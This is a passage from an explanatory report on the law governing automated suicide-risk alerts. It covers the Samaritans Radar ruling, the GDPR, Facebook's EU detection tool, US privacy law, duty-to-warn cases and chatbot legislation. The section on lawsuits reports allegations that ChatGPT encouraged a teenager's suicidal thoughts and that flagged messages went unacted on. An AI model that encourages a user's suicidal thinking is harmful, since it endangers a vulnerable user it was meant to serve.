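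The last option is for a clinician to talk to the teenager first. One expert in the 2025 study suggested offering a direct chat with a human professional. A clinician could ask whether the post was a joke, whether the teenager has a plan and whether their father is violent, and then decide with the teenager whom to tell.

Clinicians are expensive, though perhaps less so than companies would suggest. If a hypothetical platform flagged 5,000 teenagers a month and a clinician spoke to each for 30 minutes, it would need about 16 full-time clinicians, and more to cover nights and several languages. A company of Meta's size could afford many times that number. A small app could not, and public crisis services might have to take on the work without extra money.

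Some teenagers would also refuse to talk to a stranger, or stop replying halfway through. If one of them seemed to be in immediate danger, the clinician would have to act without knowing what the parents are like. A parent in the house can reach the teenager faster than anyone else, so telling the parent would usually be the best choice, unless the teenager had given some reason to fear that doing so would cause harm.

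## What the law requires and forbids

European law restricts contact alerts mainly because a warning about someone's suicide risk is health information. The United States has fewer such limits, and plaintiffs in many recent lawsuits there allege that a company noticed the danger and told nobody.

### The regulator's letter to Samaritans

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, gave its view of Samaritans' Radar app in a letter to the charity on 19 December 2014, six weeks after the charity suspended the app. The regulator at first refused Jon Baines's freedom of information request for its assessment because it was still investigating. It later released the letter, and Baines published it in full on Information Rights and Wrongs.

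The charity still denied that Radar had processed personal data. The regulator disagreed, explaining that data can be personal even without a name if someone uses them to learn about an identifiable individual, or if their use affects that individual. Radar stored Twitter user IDs, which make it easy to identify real people, and singled out some of those people to treat them differently.

Samaritans also denied being the data controller, which the Data Protection Act 1998 defined as whoever decided why and how to process the data. An agency had built and hosted Radar, and the regulator did not fully know the agency's role. But the regulator held that Samaritans was a controller because it had set up and promoted the app, so a charity can't avoid these duties by paying someone else to run the software.

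The Act gave extra protection to sensitive data, including data about mental health. The regulator thought it "highly likely" that some flagged tweets contained such data, because the charity had publicly described Radar as a way to detect people who were suicidal.

Samaritans replied that the Act allowed it to use sensitive data that people had deliberately made public. The regulator answered that organisations must handle even public information fairly, and that an email from a respected suicide charity carries much more weight than the original tweet, especially if the person wasn't in distress. It didn't decide whether the tweets counted as deliberately made public.

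The regulator doubted that Radar was fair. People were unlikely to expect their words to trigger an email about them, and nobody had told them or asked for their consent. The charity had not done a full privacy impact assessment, apparently because it thought public tweets raised no privacy issue. The regulator was also concerned about automated decisions. Radar accurately recorded what people had typed, but that was a doubtful basis for drawing conclusions about their state of mind. The regulator advised organisations not to collect people's information if they can't ask permission and aren't sure people would be comfortable with it.

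The regulator concluded that Radar "did risk causing distress to individuals" and was unlikely to comply with the Act. Baines's headline, that the app "failed to comply", is slightly stronger than that conclusion. The letter contains no penalty, and the regulator understood that nobody had complained of suffering damage and distress. The letter is an official's reasoned opinion rather than a court ruling, but in it the regulator rejects almost every part of the charity's legal defence.

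### Radar under today's law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018, and the UK kept a similar version when it left the EU. Radar would probably break these rules more clearly than it broke the rules they replaced.

The GDPR requires a legal basis for using any personal data and a further justification for using health data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the same protection covers data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly, and in 2023 it added that the protection applies whether or not the information is correct. A suicide-risk alert is therefore probably health data even if it is a false alarm.

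Samaritans would have four main justifications to choose from. The first covers data that a person has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta, the court held that the person must have clearly chosen to make the data available to the general public. Someone who tweets that they have depression has probably done so, but someone who tweets that they are tired of being alone has made public only their loneliness, not the suicide risk that the software infers from it.

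Joe Ferns of Samaritans suggested the second justification, vital interests, in 2014. Under the GDPR, it covers health data only if the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent". Like presumed consent, it therefore doesn't apply to most people who are conscious and tweeting, although a severe crisis can take away someone's capacity to decide. Vital interests also can't easily justify scanning the tweets of people who are in no danger.

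A third justification, substantial public interest, needs support in national law. The UK's Data Protection Act 2018 has a rule for protecting children and adults at risk. An organisation can sometimes use health data without consent to protect an adult who has care needs and can't protect themselves, if asking for consent would undermine the protection or isn't reasonable. This is probably the best legal argument in the UK for sending an alert without the user's permission. It might cover a call to a relative about one person in serious danger, but it would be hard to justify applying it to emails to any follower who signs up.

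The last option is explicit consent, which suits alerts to nominated contacts. The user must agree to both the scanning and the alert, and must be able to withdraw consent later.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects. If these decisions use health data, they need explicit consent or a substantial public interest. Samaritans could argue that an email has no such effect, or that the subscriber makes the real decision. But the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself a decision if a lender relies heavily on it, and an alert that leads a follower to call the police seems at least as significant as a credit score. The UK relaxed its version of this rule in 2025 for most data but kept it strict for health data. Adding a human reviewer avoids the restriction only if the reviewer can really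 reject the software's judgement.

Marks writes in *Artificial Intelligence for Suicide Prediction* that the GDPR may entitle people to "meaningful information about the logic involved". A person flagged by mistake could use this right to find out why, if they knew about the alert.

The impact assessment that Samaritans skipped would now be compulsory, because Radar looked for signs of poor mental health on a very large scale. The charity would have to consider the risk from stalkers before it sent any email alerts. If the assessment found a high risk that the charity couldn't reduce, it would have to consult the regulator before launch.

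The GDPR exempts what individuals do for purely personal or household reasons, so a woman who gets an alert about her brother and phones him has no duties under it. The exemption doesn't cover the operator, an organisation that receives an alert, or a manager who uses one to make decisions about staff. It probably doesn't cover a recipient who posts the alert publicly either. In 2003 the court refused a similar exemption to Bodil Lindqvist, a Swedish church volunteer whose website mentioned that a colleague had injured her foot.

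### Why Facebook kept its detection tool out of the EU

Ireland's Data Protection Commission had concerns about Facebook sharing information on users who might be suicidal years before the company used AI to look for them. The commission oversees Facebook for the whole EU because the company's European headquarters is in Dublin. IAPP's *Commissioner to investigate suicide alert plan* (2013) describes an arrangement that let users pass a worrying profile to Samaritans. The profile's owner then got an email with the charity's contact details. The commission asked what legal basis, "if any", allowed Facebook to share this information.

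When Facebook expanded its AI detection to most other countries in 2017, it would not confirm why it had left out the EU. A legal expert in VICE News' *Facebook legally can't roll out its suicide prevention AI in Europe* pointed to Europe's stricter rules on health information. Celedonia and colleagues describe the tool as banned in the EU for lack of specific consent.

According to the Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2020* (2021), Facebook told the commission in early 2019 that it planned to monitor posts and online interactions in the EU, identify users at risk, and pass their details to the police and voluntary organisations. It relied on the GDPR's public-interest exemption. The commission questioned the legal basis and the safeguards, and suggested that Facebook consult public health authorities first, which Facebook agreed to do. Helen Dixon, then the data protection commissioner,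 said in The Journal's *'Needed further thinking'* that the project needed more analysis and that Facebook had accepted this. The commission's concerns delayed the plan, but the report describes no formal ban.

In late 2020 Facebook proposed using the tool only to remove posts that broke its rules, and the commission had no significant concerns about that. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri (2020), wrote in *An important step towards better protecting our community in Europe* that the tool could hide a post from recommendations in the EU, or delete it if the tool identified a violation with very high confidence. It could not send the post to a human reviewer who might offer help.

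Tara Hopkins, Instagram's public policy director in Europe, said in the Irish Examiner's *Instagram brings enhanced self-harm content detection tools to the UK* that a reviewer who decided whether a user needed extra resources might be making a "mental health assessment", which would involve health data. Reviewers could still act when another user reported the post.

Software could delete a despairing post before any employee saw it, but an employee couldn't look at what the software had found in order to help the writer. This was a strange outcome, since most people would surely prefer help to deletion. The legal reason for the difference is that removing a post requires a judgement about the post, while offering help requires one about its writer.

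The exclusion may also have harmed some users. According to Mosseri, software had found more than 80% of the American accounts that the company referred to local organisations or emergency services between August and October 2020. If Europe is similar, relying on users' reports would miss most such cases there. The figure doesn't show how many of the people referred were in danger, or whether the referral helped them.

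In April 2022, after talks with the UK's health department and data protection regulator, the company began sending UK posts flagged by software to reviewers, who could contact the emergency services. The EU was then the only place where it still didn't do this.

It is unclear whether that is still true. Meta now says it uses the technology to get help to people "in many countries", but doesn't list them. It is also extending its alerts to parents to the EU. According to a photo caption in The Irish Times in July 2026, they were due in Ireland at the end of the year. If Meta reviews flagged chats there as it does elsewhere, its staff will read chats from an EU country that software has flagged for suicide risk. However, those alerts require the parent and teenager to have both accepted supervision, so they don't settle whether Meta may send help to an adult whose public post its software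 flagged.

### Rules about harmful content

Other European laws require platforms to deal with dangerous posts without requiring them to alert anyone's friends. The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires services to protect children from content that encourages suicide or self-harm. The communications regulator, Ofcom, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its global turnover, whichever is higher.

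Fenwick (2026), in *Online Suicide and Self-harming Communications*, criticises Ofcom's guidance for encouraging companies to treat some of the posts people make before an attempt merely as violations, rather than as chances to intervene, for instance by referring the writer to Samaritans. This criticism also applies to contact alerts, because a company that fears a large fine has a strong reason to delete a borderline post quickly, and friends can't respond to a post they never see. The Act also requires platforms to protect free expression, but Fenwick finds little evidence that Ofcom is acting against companies that remove too much.

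The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms that suspect a crime threatening someone's life to tell the authorities. Attempting suicide is generally not a crime in EU countries, so this duty would usually apply only if someone else was involved, for example by encouraging the attempt.

### What American privacy law leaves out

The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) applies only to health care providers, insurers and certain companies that work with them, though Americans often assume that it protects all health information. As Marks explains, HIPAA therefore protects a hospital's prediction of suicide risk but usually not a social media company's.

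Extending HIPAA to platforms would not outlaw alerts to a user's contacts. HIPAA lets a doctor share information to prevent a serious and imminent threat if the recipient is reasonably able to prevent it, and a relative can qualify. The change would do more to stop companies from selling suicide-risk predictions than to stop them from warning a user's relatives.

The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 may matter more for private messages, because it generally forbids companies that carry messages for the public from disclosing their contents. Its emergency exception covers disclosure to government bodies, such as the police, but not to a friend. The Act defines contents to include information about a message's "substance, purport, or meaning", so an alert that a user has discussed suicide might count even if it quotes nothing. A company may disclose the contents if the sender consents.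 American law may therefore make it easier for a company to call the police than to tell a friend the user hasn't chosen. It is uncertain how far the Act covers conversations with a chatbot.

Some state laws fill part of the gap left by HIPAA. Marks notes that California's consumer privacy law covers health information that companies infer, and lets people ask to see or delete it. But it exempts nonprofits such as Crisis Text Line, so it wouldn't apply to a charity like Samaritans. Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, explicitly covers health information that algorithms infer from other data. It requires consent to collect or share such information beyond what is needed for a service the person asked for.

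In 2019 Marks found that federal agencies had taken little or no interest in suicide prediction. That has begun to change. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children. The orders set no rules about alerts.

### Marks's proposals

Marks makes several proposals for regulating suicide prediction outside health care:

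- Companies would publish their algorithms, or at least the factors they consider and what happened after they intervened.
- The Food and Drug Administration would regulate the software as a medical device.
- Licensed health professionals would oversee predictions.
- Independent committees would approve research and monitor whether programmes are safe and effective.
- Users could opt out and delete predictions about themselves.
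- Companies would not use predictions for advertising or share them with third parties.
- Gentle responses, such as a referral to counselling, would take priority over police visits.

Publishing outcomes would probably help most, because without them nobody can tell whether these programmes work. Publishing the full algorithm is riskier, since a user could learn how to avoid an alert. Device regulation would require companies to produce evidence that the software works, but it could discourage charities and small companies from trying. The ban on sharing would need an exception for recipients the user has chosen, or it would rule out contact alerts.

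Restricting the sale of predictions could also conflict with the constitutional right to free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that limited the sale of doctors' prescribing records. Marks thinks a state might avoid that outcome by banning sharing altogether or allowing it only for a few purposes, such as research.

The law professor Jack Balkin has also proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries", which would owe their users care, loyalty and confidentiality, as doctors and lawyers do. Celedonia and colleagues support this idea for suicide detection, and report that Mark Zuckerberg called it "intuitive" but asked who would decide what is in people's best interests. That question is the main difficulty for contact alerts, because the duty of care may favour telling a user's mother while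 the duty of confidentiality favours silence. Lawmakers would still have to say when one duty overrides the other.

### The duty to warn

People who want platforms to send alerts often cite the legal duty that American therapists sometimes have to break confidentiality. The duty comes from a California case. Prosenjit Poddar killed Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969 after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. Campus police had briefly detained him at the psychologist's request, but nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the state's Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Many other states have since required or allowed therapists to warn potential victims.

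The *Tarasoff* duty to warn doesn't transfer easily to suicide, where the patient and the potential victim are the same person. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), parents sued a psychiatrist who had not told them that their daughter was suicidal. A California appeal court refused to extend the duty to suicide, partly because therapy depends on confidentiality. Therapists still have to treat suicidal patients with reasonable care, and may be liable if they don't. They are often allowed to tell a relative, but this permission doesn't create a duty to do so.

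Courts have also been reluctant to impose duties on people who aren't clinicians. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the parents of a young man who died by suicide sued the pastors who had counselled him. California's Supreme Court held that the pastors had no duty to refer him to a professional. A platform could argue that it has a weaker relationship with its users than a pastor has with a member of his church.

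Schools are the main exception. In *Eisel v. Board of Education* (1991), a 13-year-old in Maryland had told friends that she intended to kill herself. The friends told school counsellors, who questioned her. She denied it, and the counsellors did not tell her father. Maryland's highest court held that school counsellors who know of a pupil's suicidal intent must make reasonable attempts to prevent the suicide, which can include warning a parent.

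*Nguyen v. Massachusetts Institute of Technology* (2018) imposed a limited duty on universities in Massachusetts. The duty applies when a university actually knows that a student has stated plans to die by suicide, or has attempted suicide recently or while enrolled there. Staff may then have to get the student professional help and, if the student refuses it, notify the student's emergency contact. The court found that MIT had not breached any duty.

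The *Nguyen* ruling is probably the closest model for a duty to alert a user's contacts. It requires actual knowledge, so it wouldn't force a company to scan everyone. The duty also starts with professional help, then turns to a person the student has already named. But a university knows its students and has staff on campus, whereas a platform may know only a username.

### Lawsuits against AI companies

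Families are suing AI companies in American courts over the deaths of relatives. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. They allege that its systems flagged 377 of his messages to ChatGPT for self-harm, 23 of them with over 90% confidence, and that nobody intervened. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death. It says that he misused ChatGPT and that the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

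In another case, the mother of Joshua Enneking, a 26-year-old from Florida, sued in November 2025. She alleges that ChatGPT told him OpenAI might report imminent and specific plans to the authorities, and that nobody came when he described his. If this is true, he may have been relying on an alert that the system never sent.

The families in these lawsuits argue that the company failed to alert anyone, and also that its chatbot encouraged suicidal thoughts and was badly designed. The added claims give them a stronger case than the parents in *Bellah* had, because people who help create a danger usually have a greater legal duty than people who only learn of it. A court could therefore rule for a family without deciding that companies must alert anyone.

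An earlier case did not resolve the question. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had grown attached to a chatbot character. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, and in January 2026 the companies agreed to settle.

Companies sued over a user's suicide mainly argue that suicide is the person's own act and that Section 230, a US federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post. The first defence has often succeeded in American courts, though less often where the defendant had a duty to prevent the suicide. The second fits a traditional social network better than a chatbot, because a chatbot's replies are the company's own product.

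### State chatbot laws and Sammy's Law

New York and California have passed laws on how companion chatbots must respond to suicidal users. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and refer the user to a crisis service. The state can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

California's law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. Operators must have and publish a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The procedure must include referring users who express thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. From July 2027, operators must report each year how many referrals they made. People harmed by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

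Neither law requires the operator to tell a friend or parent. Both leave the user to decide whether to contact the service. This avoids most of the privacy problems of alerts but does little for someone who ignores the message. California's annual reports will show how often chatbots make referrals, but not what happens to users afterwards.

Sammy's Law is a federal bill that would make it much easier to alert parents. It would require large social media platforms to give monitoring software access to a child's account if a parent, or a child aged 13 or over, asked for it. The software companies would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission and could tell parents only about listed dangers, which include suicide. The bill is named after Sammy Chapman, a 16-year-old who died in 2021 after taking a drug containing fentanyl he had bought through Snapchat.

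Supporters reasonably complain that the monitoring apps parents already buy work poorly when platforms block them. Limiting what parents see would protect some of a teenager's secrets. But the bill would give more companies access to children's private messages, and a parent could authorise this without the child's agreement. A teenager with an abusive parent would therefore have less protection than under Instagram's supervision, which parent and teenager must both accept.

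In December 2025 a House subcommittee sent the bill to the full Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill will lapse if both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### Who is liable for a harmful or missed alert

Suppose an operator emails a woman's former partner that she may be suicidal, and he uses this to threaten her. He is responsible for his threats, but in the EU she could also claim compensation from the operator under the GDPR if the alert was unlawful. She would have to prove that she suffered harm, but the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that the harm doesn't have to reach any minimum level of seriousness. The UK also allows claims for distress.

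An American might find this much harder. The usual claim for revealing private facts requires publicity to many people, and an email to one man rarely counts. A defamation claim would probably fail if the alert said only that she "may" be at risk. She could argue that the operator was careless in choosing him, especially if she had asked it not to contact him.

Responsibility is even more divided when the recipient calls the police. In *Case v. Montana* (2026), a man's former girlfriend told the police he had threatened suicide on the phone. Officers entered his home without a warrant, and one shot and wounded him. The Supreme Court held the entry lawful because the officers had an objectively reasonable basis for believing that he needed emergency help. Marks doubts that a prediction from secret software with unknown accuracy should be enough to justify such an entry. A friend who calls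 the police in good faith is unlikely to be liable for what officers do next, so the person who is hurt may have no one they can successfully sue.

| Party | After a harmful alert | After a missed alert |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Fairly likely to be liable in Europe if the alert was unlawful; harder to sue in the US | Unclear; the risk is greater if it promised alerts or contributed to the danger |
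| Recipient | Liable for threats or abuse; rarely for an honest call to the police | Usually not liable, with exceptions for parents and in some countries |
| Clinician or school | May be liable for breaking confidentiality without good reason | May be liable for careless treatment or, for some schools, for not telling a parent |

Celedonia and colleagues ask what responsibility someone bears if they flag a person's suicidal intent but don't report it. In American law, strangers generally have no duty to rescue one another. But someone who takes on protecting another person can be liable for doing it carelessly, if the carelessness increases the danger or the person relied on that protection. A company that offers contact alerts and then ignores a reviewer's urgent warning could therefore be in a worse legal position than one that never offered them.

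Families also have to show that an alert would probably have prevented the death, which usually means a chance of more than 50%. If 1 true alert in 100 saves a life, as in the invented example earlier, a typical claim would fail even if the company had been careless. But parents who were at home that evening and would have gone straight to their son's room could show a much higher chance, and would have a far better case than a friend in another city.

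The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some claims easier. It covers products sold from 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software as a product. People can claim for death or medically recognised psychological harm caused by a defect without proving that the company was careless. They would still have to persuade a court that an alert system that missed somebody was defective, which may be hard because every such system misses some people.

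Recipients face less legal risk. A friend in the US who sleeps through an alert or doubts it is almost certainly not liable. But in France it can be a crime not to help someone in danger if you could have done so safely. An automated message that may well be a false alarm is weak evidence that the recipient knew of the danger, but someone who phoned, heard a clear threat and did nothing might be at greater legal risk.

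A company that is liable only for missed alerts will alert too many people on weak evidence, and one that is liable only for harmful alerts may stop looking for users at risk. Lawmakers could protect companies from lawsuits over honest mistakes, provided the companies get consent, have their software independently tested and publish the results. A company would lose that protection if it ignored its own reviewers or alerted someone the user had told it never to contact.
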